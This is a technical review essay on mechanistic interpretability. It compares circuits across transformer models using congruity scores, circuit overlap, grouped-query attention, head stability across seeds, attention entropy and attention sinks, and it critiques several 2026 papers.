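In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare two models without first explaining either. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such model, so their method uses a sample of them.

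For each model, they make variants by changing components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the interpretation intact. They then check whether model 1 has internal representations closer to those of its own variant or to those of model 2, where "closer" means that a linear map can convert one set into the other more accurately. They repeat the check starting from model 2. If $s$ counts how often a model is at least as close to its own variant over $n$ rounds of two checks, the score, called congruity, is

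$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s = 2n$ and congruity is 0. If the other model is closer half the time, $s = n$ and congruity is 1, because the representations give no way to tell the two apart.

They first tested the method on models with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between models with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

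On the John-and-Mary task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, the families also differ in training data and architecture, either of which could make their representations less alike. A stronger test would use models from different families that share an algorithm, or models from the same family that use different algorithms.

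The method also depends on having the right circuit. If researchers miss a component that the task needs, changing that component may produce a variant that no longer works in the same way. This is a concern for the John-and-Mary task, because GPT-2 small's published circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests.

Sun and Toneva compared hand-designed models with one another and language models with one another, but not the two kinds on the same task. Adhikari's two-head model and a Pythia model would be a natural pair for that comparison. Researchers would have to match each symbolic input to an English sentence and restrict the comparison to information about the names. Pythia's activations contain much more about the sentence than the two-head model's eight dimensions can hold, so without this restriction the score could be low even if both models chose the name in the same way.

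## Where circuits sit and how stable they are

The same mechanism can be arranged differently in two models. In one, it may use more heads, share those heads with several other tasks, or sit in a later layer. A researcher who has found a circuit in one model needs to know which of these differences to expect in the next.

### Measuring a layout

The simplest measure of a circuit is its size. If a model has components $M$ and a circuit uses the subset $C$, the circuit's share of the model is $|C|/|M|$. A circuit with more components can still be a smaller share of its model. For example, three of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B are a smaller share than two of the 384 in Pythia-1.4B.

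Bayat Makou and colleagues measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The same measure works for heads. What counts as high overlap depends on the size of the circuits relative to the model. McCann's search kept six of the bracket model's eight heads. Any two sets of six heads out of eight share at least four, so their overlap is at least 0.5, and random sets average 0.61. Random sets of five heads from Pythia-70m's 48 average 0.06, so an overlap of 0.6 would be striking there but is about what chance predicts in the bracket model.

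The Jaccard index works within one training run, where a head keeps its number. It fails for heads from different seeds because, as Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 2 and 5, weights included, changes nothing, since the layer just adds up their outputs. Layers do have a fixed order, so we can compare positions by relative depth,

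$$r = \frac{l}{L},$$

where $l$ is the layer, counting from 1, and $L$ is the number of layers.

| | Bracket model (2 layers) | Pythia-70m (6 layers) | Pythia-410M (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth of the first layer | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Relative depth of the second layer | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Layers left after the second | 0 | 4 | 22 |

"Layer 1" is one of two layers in the bracket model but one of six in Pythia-70m. Many papers number layers from 0, which makes "layer 1" the last layer of the bracket model and the second layer of Pythia-70m.

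Relative depth can mislead too. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the earliest it can appear is the second layer. That layer has a relative depth of 1.00 in a two-layer model but 0.33 in Pythia-70m. Relative depth combines the number of layers before a component, which limits what it can read, with the number after it, which limits what the model can still do with its output.

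### Exact tasks and language tasks in the same model

The bracket model and Pythia-70m differ in both task and training, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Giving both kinds of task to one pretrained language model keeps size, architecture and training the same.

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report such a comparison for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. They trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but also learn how features in one layer predict features in the next. They linked these features into a graph according to how strongly each affects later ones, grouped related features, and trained a second neural network to identify features likely to belong to a circuit. The table shows their results for Pythia-2.8B, where "accuracy kept" is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full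 model's.

| Task | Nodes | Edges | Accuracy kept | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 156 | 2,534 | 89% | not reported |
| Factual questions | 234 | 3,412 | 88% | 0.78 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 423 | 7,834 | 83% | 0.68 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 612 | 14,234 | 76% | 0.58 |

The exact task has the smallest circuit, and the tasks have the same order by circuit size in Llama-7B, where circuits range from 198 to 734 nodes. The paper also concludes that language tasks have lower modularity, with scores of 0.55 to 0.78 across models, but it gives no scores for algorithmic tasks to compare these with.

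The scores are also hard to interpret. The paper defines modularity as the weight of edges within modules divided by the weight of edges between them. By that definition, even the circuit with the highest score, 0.78, has more weight between modules than within them, so it would be odd to call it modular. If the scores are instead the fraction of weight within modules, the stated definition is wrong.

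The circuit sizes have problems of their own:

- The method leaves out attention heads, which move information between words. Working out what a pronoun refers to depends on them.
- The paper doesn't report the full models' accuracy. If a model scores 60% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, a circuit that only guesses keeps 83% of its accuracy. We also don't know whether GPT-2 small can add modulo 113 at all.
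- The paper describes wave patterns in the addition circuits at frequencies corresponding to divisors of 113. But 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and 113.
- It lists an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small that took four hours. With 6,144 features in each of 12 layers, no computer could try every subset in that time.

Uddin and colleagues acknowledge the missing attention heads and share their code only on request. Until someone reproduces the results, they are weak evidence that exact tasks have compact circuits in language models.

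Better-documented results from Pythia-70m don't show this pattern, so an exact rule doesn't guarantee a small circuit. Copying a repeated sequence has an exact rule, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found far larger circuits for it than for subject–verb agreement.

### When heads share keys and values

The size of a circuit also depends on the architecture. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Matching queries against keys decides where the head attends, and the values carry the information it moves. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. If there are $h$ heads, numbered from 0, and $n$ sets of keys and values, head $i$ computes

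$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_g, \qquad g = \left\lfloor \frac{i\,n}{h} \right\rfloor,$$

where $d$ is the size of a head and $g$ is the number of its group.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took for the John-and-Mary task, copying in random sequences, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

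| Model | Heads | Heads per group | John-and-Mary | Copying | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. But a single removal disables different numbers of heads in the two model families. According to an appendix, removing one set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven heads that use it.

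Counting individual heads reverses the result for the John-and-Mary task in the larger models. Pythia-1.4B fails the task after losing 2 of its 384 heads (0.5%), and Qwen2.5-1.5B after losing 6 of its 336 (1.8%). For copying, the comparison depends on whether the six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B were in the same group or different ones, since six groups would contain 36 heads. The difference on facts remains, with 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B and six in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

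Even the result on facts may not reflect a circuit specific to facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important heads for the John-and-Mary task are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, and the most important head for facts is head 6 of the same layer, all in one group. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single first-layer group is again the most important for both tasks. A group that matters this much to both tasks may do something basic that the whole model depends on, like the shared components that Li and Subramani found. Venkatesh's control, removing a random head from a middle layer, can't rule this out. Removing the first-layer group and measuring performance on unrelated tasks would test this possibility.

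The comparison between Qwen2.5 and Pythia has other limitations. Venkatesh finds no working induction heads in Pythia-160M, but the copying test may have been too hard for that model, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it copies repeated sequences with over 90% accuracy. Qwen2.5 received the facts as questions, while Pythia received them as sentences to complete. The families also differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of architecture would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

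The choice of prompts also mattered a great deal. Pythia-6.9B took 93 removals on the facts that all three Pythia models got right, but only four on the larger, harder set of facts that it got right itself.

### Heads with more than one job

Circuits for different tasks overlap when the same heads serve both. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, measured this from the weights, without running the models on any text. For each head they computed

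$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U,$$

where $E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_{VO}$ turns what the head reads into what it writes, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the logit of "Paris" when it attends to "France".

They tested 20 relations in four categories: knowledge, grammar, translation and simple algorithms such as giving a word's first letter. If $D$ is a list of token pairs that have a relation, a head's score is the share of pairs for which the second token is among the $k$ that the head promotes most:

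$$\phi = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[t \in \operatorname{top}_k(M_s)\big].$$

$M_s$ is the row for the first token, and $k$ was 10 for most relations. A head counted as performing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

In Pythia-12B, removing the heads that this method identified cut accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to 0%, but accuracy on control tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing the same number of random heads left accuracy at naming capitals at 95%. The effect was less specific for turning adjectives into comparatives, where removing the relevant heads cut accuracy from 91% to 20% but also lowered accuracy on control tasks from 92% to 63%.

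Among heads with at least one identified relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL performed relations from more than one category, compared with 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models (6.9B and 12B) and 11% in both Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B). Heads therefore tended to be more specialised in larger models, but this comparison is across model families that differ in much more than size.

Heads in Quirke and Barez's two-head addition model shared work in a similar way. If heads share work because there are few of them, we should expect a lot of sharing in Pythia-70m, which has 48 heads and performs far more tasks than an addition model. Nobody has yet run this method on Pythia-70m.

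Elhelo and Geva also noticed that heads in the same group in Llama 3.1 often implement the same or similar relations. This partly supports Venkatesh's way of counting. If the heads in a group do one job between them, it makes sense to treat the group as one unit, although that unit is larger than a Pythia head.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits for four tasks throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

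Individual attention heads in Pythia-160M changed function during training. One head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head (which, given "Thursday", promotes "Friday") lost its function just as a head in the last layer took it on. The model's performance on the tasks barely changed.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers measured three steps of the John-and-Mary circuit. For each step, they compared the expected heads with all the heads that could have affected it:

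$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could affect this step}}.$$

If removing the S-inhibition heads changes the name movers' contribution by 1.2 logits, and removing every earlier head changes it by 2, the score is 60%. The scores were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in which name movers and copy-suppression heads determine the name. After the circuit had formed, the scores stayed stable in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, but Pythia-160M's did not.

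This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change, but it covers only one task. Tigges and colleagues also left Pythia-70m out of the test because it doesn't learn the John-and-Mary task.

The set of components in each circuit fluctuated more during training in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M than in larger models. Part of this difference may be due to circuit size, because replacing one component changes a smaller circuit proportionally more. If overlap is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either version of the circuit, one replacement lowers it to 4/6, or 0.67, in a circuit of five, but only to 49/51, or 0.96, in a circuit of 50.

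Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit. But Pythia-2.8B has about 20 times as many heads and MLPs as Pythia-70m, so a circuit could gain components and still shrink as a share of the model. The search also started with a ceiling of 5% of the edges, so we shouldn't treat the circuits' small size as an independent finding.

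### Matching heads across seeds

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared seeds by matching heads on their attention patterns. They took a head $h$ in one model, found the most similar head in the same layer of each other seed, and averaged the similarities:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_h(p),\,A_j^{(n)}(p)\big).$$

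$N$ is the number of seeds, $P$ is a set of prompts, and $A_j^{(n)}(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $j$ in seed $n$ on prompt $p$, flattened into a vector.

In small language models with 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers, heads in the middle layers were the least stable. Each design with up to eight layers was trained with 50 seeds, and the largest with five. In one eight-layer design, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, a relative depth of 0.63. The least stable layer of the 8- and 12-layer models usually had a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

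All of these models learned from ordinary text, so depth alone can change how stable heads look. If a two-layer bracket model had more stable heads than Pythia-70m, the difference could come from depth rather than from the bracket model's exact task. A fair baseline would be a two-layer language model.

A high score on this measure doesn't always mean that two heads do similar things. Suppose one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the first. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their patterns agree only at the first position, where there is nothing else to attend to, so the cosine is $1/n$. That is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50, so unrelated heads look more alike on short prompts. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower stability on longer prompts. Two attention-sink heads would also match almost perfectly, whatever else they do.

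Switching from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, which adds weight decay, made heads in the deeper models clearly more stable but barely changed the models' accuracy at predicting text. Models that perform about equally well can therefore differ in how reproducible their heads are.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads. Its stability was measured with centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotation. The result fits McCann's finding that Pythia-70m models trained with different seeds look unrelated until a rotation lines them up. But the scores for the stream and the heads use different scales, so we can't tell how much more stable the stream is.

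Trott's study of previous-token heads used seeds of Pythia itself. For each head, he averaged the attention from each token to the one before it,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

over sentences from ten English stories, in nine seeds of each model size.

He found the same regular timing across model sizes as well as seeds. A single curve fitted to the strongest head in every model explained 95% of the variation over training. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. Some of the agreement comes from how the checkpoints are spaced, because there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, when the heads start to form.

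Position varied even among Pythia-14M models, which all have six layers. The strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, so even for such a simple head, knowing its layer in one seed gives only a rough idea of where to look in another. Trott measured attention without removing any heads, so we don't know whether the matched heads matter equally to each model.

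### Does the same layer do the same job?

*Start Making Sense(s)* lets us compare how a small and a larger Pythia model represent ambiguous words. "Lamb", for example, means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The study measured the distance between a model's two vectors for "lamb" and tested how well such distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

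In Pythia-14M, layer 3 gave the best predictions, though it explained only 15% of the variation in the ratings. Two heads in that layer attended strongly from the noun to the word before it. The researchers set these heads' query and key weights to zero, which spreads their attention evenly but still lets them move information. Over the course of training, this removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's predictive power than doing the same to other heads in layer 3.

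*Start Making Sense(s)* tested only layer-3 heads in Pythia-14M, so its results don't show that the ability is located in layer 3. In about half of the other seeds, the head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 4.

Pythia-410M explained 52% of the variation, and its heads were more flexible. Several still attended to the relevant word when the researchers inserted "sort of" before the noun or used a verb as the clue. In Pythia-14M, one of the two heads just attended to the previous word. But removing six of the flexible heads from Pythia-410M had about a thirtieth of the effect of removing the two heads from Pythia-14M, and it had no effect in layer 24, where the model did best. Six heads are 1.6% of the heads in Pythia-410M, while two are 8% of those in Pythia-14M, so we would expect a somewhat weaker effect even if no other heads acted as backups.

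The six heads in Pythia-410M were in layers 1, 2, 4 and 6, close to layer 3 in Pythia-14M. Their relative depths were 0.04 to 0.25, compared with 0.50 in Pythia-14M. Layer number matches better than relative depth here, perhaps because attending to a nearby word needs little earlier processing, however many layers follow.

A number-comparison task gives the opposite result. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six language models questions such as "Is 1987 > 1923?" They ran each model with the numbers swapped, inserted one head's output from the original question, and measured what share of the original answer's lead this restored. They also plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variance to see where "yes" and "no" questions separated.

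| Model | Layers | Relative depth of strongest head | Relative depth where answers separate | Lead restored by strongest head | By the next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 37% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 23% | 9% |
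| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.62 | 0.43 (partly) | 8% | 7% |

In the Qwen models, the strongest heads are in layers 18 to 25, but their relative depths all fall between 0.64 and 0.69. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the answers separate earlier, before the strongest head acts. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen circuit doesn't generalize to other families, where the computation is more spread out.

The scores support the description "spread out" for Gemma 2 but not for Llama 3, where the gap between the strongest head and the next is larger than in any Qwen model. The plots are also a limited test, because they could miss an answer that lies in a direction with little variance. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head four layers earlier feeds both of the strongest heads, so some of the relevant information must exist before the answers visibly separate. A linear probe at each layer would be a more sensitive test.

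These results also bear on Venkatesh's explanation, because grouped-query attention evidently doesn't produce a concentrated circuit on its own. All six models use it, sharing keys and values between heads, yet Gemma 2 has no dominant head for this task.

Measuring depth as a fraction of the model's layers, rather than by layer number, can reverse a trend. Venkatesh reports that the most important head for the John-and-Mary task moves deeper as Pythia models grow, from the 9th layer to the 13th and then the 17th. But these models have 12, 24 and 32 layers, so the head's relative depth falls from 0.75 to 0.54 and then 0.53.

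Some evidence suggests that layers at similar relative depths do similar work. When Bali and colleagues placed heads from all their designs on one map according to their activations, the heads clustered by relative depth. Elhelo and Geva used GPT-4o to look for a recognisable pattern in each head of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, and found one in 60–96% of heads in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the earliest and last layers. However, their method describes a head only through pairs of vocabulary tokens, so it may miss orderly behaviour in early heads.

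If layers form stages, a deep model may have several layers per stage and be able to lose one. McCann's ablations of whole layers showed that Pythia-70m has no spare layers. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, Venkatesh removed all the attention heads in one layer at a time, and no single removal eliminated more than 30% of accuracy on the easier facts. This test isn't equivalent to McCann's, because it left the MLPs in place. On the harder facts, removing the heads of one middle layer of Pythia-6.9B eliminated all of its accuracy.

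## Entropy of attention and of the data

"Entropy" has two meanings here. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. Data entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, even for a perfect model. Either can be high when the other is low. For example, a head that counts brackets can have high attention entropy on a task with no data entropy, while a head that copies a word can have almost no attention entropy on ordinary text, where the next token is often unpredictable.

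### Measuring how spread out attention is

If a head at position $i$ gives weight $a_{ij}$ to position $j$, its entropy there is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}.$$

The table shows three heads that can each attend to 64 positions.

| Head | Where its attention goes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/64 to every position | 6 bits |
| One-hot | all to one position | 0 bits |
| Sink | 95% to the first token, the rest spread evenly over the other 63 | 0.59 bits |

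For the sink, the first token contributes 0.070 bits and the other 63 together contribute 0.515.

The maximum entropy of a head's attention depends on how many positions the head can see. It is 1.58 bits in the three-token addition model and 11 bits at the end of Pythia's 2,048-token context. In a 64-token text, a head that attends uniformly averages 4.6 bits across all positions, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, therefore divides entropy by its maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1.

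It also calculates the entropy for each input before averaging. If a head attends to exactly one token, but a different one in each prompt, its entropy is zero every time, even though its average attention pattern could look uniform.

### One value, several jobs

The depth-counting head in McCann's bracket model attends almost evenly, so its attention entropy should be near the maximum. This head is also the most important, since ablating it raised the loss by 23.00. The bracket-matching head, by contrast, has to attend selectively.

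McCann judged how selective each head is partly by the size of the matrix that sets its attention scores. The size was 0.37 for the depth counter and 4.64 for the matching head, but 16.65 for a second-layer head that McCann also describes as averaging evenly. Measuring that head's attention entropy on actual strings would show whether it does average evenly.

Low entropy is just as ambiguous. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports that induction heads in protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences, tend to have lower entropy than other heads. These heads are useful, but an attention sink with the same entropy may contribute almost nothing. In the tabular transformer, two first-layer heads both had a normalised entropy of 0.22 on one task, but only one mattered to the predictions.

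| | Working | Contributing little |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy | counting bracket depth | a head that has not learned a pattern yet |
| Low entropy | matching brackets, copying a word | an attention sink |

### Why attention sinks form

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head can't stop attending. But it can attend to a token whose value vector, the information the head would move, is close to zero. If the first token's value vector has length 0.1, the others have length 1, and the first token gets 95% of the attention, the head's output has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145.

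Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has unusually short value vectors. Its keys point in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which gives it high attention scores. They then trained small language models with an extra key whose value was fixed at zero. About 73% of heads used that key as a sink, and none used the first token.

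They also replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to one. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the model predicted text about as well as with softmax. In models with a billion parameters, the share fell from 45% to 2.5%.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, a model must output zero until a trigger token appears, then output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the marker that opens the sequence. A one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the opening marker at every position except the trigger. It can't instead output zero by giving every token a value of zero, because it would then have nothing to average at the trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a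 sink at some position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task without a sink.

The theorem covers models made only of attention layers, so it doesn't prove that every sink in a language model has this cause, but it shows that sinks are not specific to natural language. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) also studies sinks in two-layer models trained on an artificial copying task. Sinks probably depend on whether a head is sometimes idle. The bracket model's depth counter has to operate at every position, and the addition model always has to use both numbers, so neither has an obvious use for a sink.

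Researchers disagree about whether sinks only absorb attention that heads don't need elsewhere. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an alternative view that the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. The sink token may also matter more than many of the heads that attend to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the beginning-of-sequence token can badly damage a model, even if many of its sink heads are expendable.

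### Detecting a sink

Gu and colleagues average the attention that the first token receives over a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1},$$

and count a head as a sink if this exceeds 0.3 with $T = 64$. By this test, sinks occur even in Pythia-14M, and larger Pythia models tend to have more of them.

The test doesn't work on very short inputs. A uniform head scores 0.07 on 64 tokens, but it scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61 on the addition model's three tokens, so every uniform head in that model would count as a sink. A uniform head falls below the threshold only when the input has at least ten tokens.

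A head can also look idle on one kind of text and be active on another. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia articles. Another head, in Gemma 7B, acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Entropy and sink scores therefore need to come from the same prompts as the ablation. A head with a high sink score still needs to be ablated, because such a head can matter to the task. The sink head that Li and Subramani found in all six of their task circuits had passed an importance screen on each task.

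### Almost random attention in a working model

Wen and colleagues, whose bracket models rarely used attention like a stack, also worked out what such a model's attention has to satisfy. Their main theorem is about two-layer transformers that predict the next bracket. It assumes that:

- the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket;
- training minimises squared error, and the model predicts as well as possible on strings of every length;
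- LayerNorm rescales the second layer's attention output to a fixed length;
- every bracket's value vector affects that output.

A matched pair such as "()" never changes which bracket may come next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. For example, when "[" and "(" are each followed by 1,000 copies of "()", the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first string and ")" in the second. If the first bracket contributes a signal of length 1 and each pair leaves a remainder of 0.1 in some other direction, the remainders add up to 100. After rescaling, the signal that distinguishes the two strings is only about 1% of the output, and with enough pairs it disappears.

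Let $s(x, y)$ be the score that bracket $x$ gets when $y$ attends to it, before softmax. For the contributions to cancel, each matched pair must satisfy

$$s(\text{open}, y) - s(\text{close}, y) = s(\text{open}, y') - s(\text{close}, y')$$

for any two closing brackets $y$ and $y'$. This allows very different attention patterns. A head can give the closing bracket twice as much weight as the opening one, for example, if its value vector is half as long and points the opposite way. Uniform attention also meets the condition, and models that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

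Models trained normally learned very different attention patterns. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. The theorem describes which patterns can work but doesn't predict which ones training will find. When the researchers supplied the first layer's output directly, as the theorem assumes, the difference fell to 0.24 for one way of encoding type and depth.

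How well the pairs cancelled was a better guide to performance. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, models with poorer cancellation were less accurate. A training penalty that improved cancellation also improved accuracy. Cancellation cannot be measured from the attention patterns alone, because it also depends on the value vectors.

The result is also a counterexample for larger transformers, because extra layers and heads only add more possible solutions. An attention pattern therefore can't establish on its own which algorithm a model uses. Inspecting a single weight matrix can't establish this either, since Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can compute different functions while sharing an identical weight matrix. The patterns in Pythia may still matter, but researchers have to test whether they do.

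### Patterns that appear during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. The four tasks were copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list and the John-and-Mary task. For each seed, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was correct.

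The abilities appeared suddenly, at different times in different seeds, and on average earlier in larger models. All ten seeds learned string copying at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. A mechanism missing from one seed of Pythia-70m may therefore be present in another.

The researchers then took attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the jump in performance. This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint failed mainly because of its attention patterns. Whether 16 heads is a small number depends on the model, and in Pythia-70m it is a third of all heads.

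Before choosing the 16 heads, they removed those that were turning into sinks, meaning heads whose attention to the first token increased from every position. Many of the most influential heads at early checkpoints were among those removed. The filter makes heads with readable patterns easier to find, but it also removes heads whose changes raised the probability of the right answer. Part of the improvement may come from heads learning to affect the output less, and repeating the experiment with only the excluded heads would measure how much.

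Baherwani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on an exact task, in which each output bit indicates whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. The loss on one output bit dropped abruptly while the attention entropy of two heads fell, as the heads went from attending nearly uniformly to focusing on the right inputs. When they added the correct pattern to every head's attention scores, the model learned almost at once.

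Learning doesn't always lower attention entropy, though. With 32 input bits, models mostly learned only the two extremes of the task, where the answer depends on one bit or on all 32. Attending equally to all 32 gives the maximum attention entropy, 5 bits.

### When sinks appear, and whether they are idle

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked sinks and induction heads during the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The table shows when each model first had at least three strong induction heads, and when at least half of its heads were sinks.

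| Model | Three induction heads | Half of heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 419 billion |

Sinks therefore became widespread long after copying began, although in Pythia 1B they were already 11% of heads at 6 billion tokens. Xu's definition is also broad enough to include heads with high entropy. A head can qualify when the first token gets 30 times the average attention of the others, which is about 11% of the total in a 256-token sequence. If the remaining attention is spread evenly, such a head has an entropy of about 7.6 bits out of a possible 8.

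No sinks appeared in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint. Xu calls this an architectural property, but Ran-Milo's one-layer model develops a strong sink in its only layer. The difference may arise because Ran-Milo's sequences open with a special marker, whereas a language model may need a few layers to make an ordinary first word stand out. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues saw the first token's vector become unusually large only after the earliest layers. The absence of sinks from a two-layer bracket model could therefore reflect its depth, its inputs or its task.

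Xu also tested heads that had lost their induction pattern. Three such heads in Pythia 1B became sinks. Removing them lowered copying accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but raised it by 0.3 points at the end of training, about the same effect as removing random heads from the same layers. One OLMoE head that became a sink was similarly unimportant by the end. Another OLMoE head switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, far more than removing random heads did.

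These results support treating many sinks as idle, but like Xu's other results, they come from models with very low accuracy on the copying test and only one training run per model. By the end of training, more than half of Pythia 1B's heads were sinks, so the random controls probably also contained many sinks. The ablations tested only copying, so a head that looks idle here may do something else.

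### The loss that no model can remove

A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token, the expected loss is

$$L = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

$H(p)$ is the data entropy, and no model's loss can get below it. The KL term is the model's error. In modular addition, the input fixes the answer, so $H(p) = 0$ and the loss can approach zero. For text, $H(p)$ is above zero because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's estimate that each letter of printed English carries about 1 bit of information, compared with 4.8 bits if all letters and the space were equally likely. Nobody knows the exact entropy of the Pile, so we can't say how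 much of Pythia-70m's loss of 3.13 nats is error.

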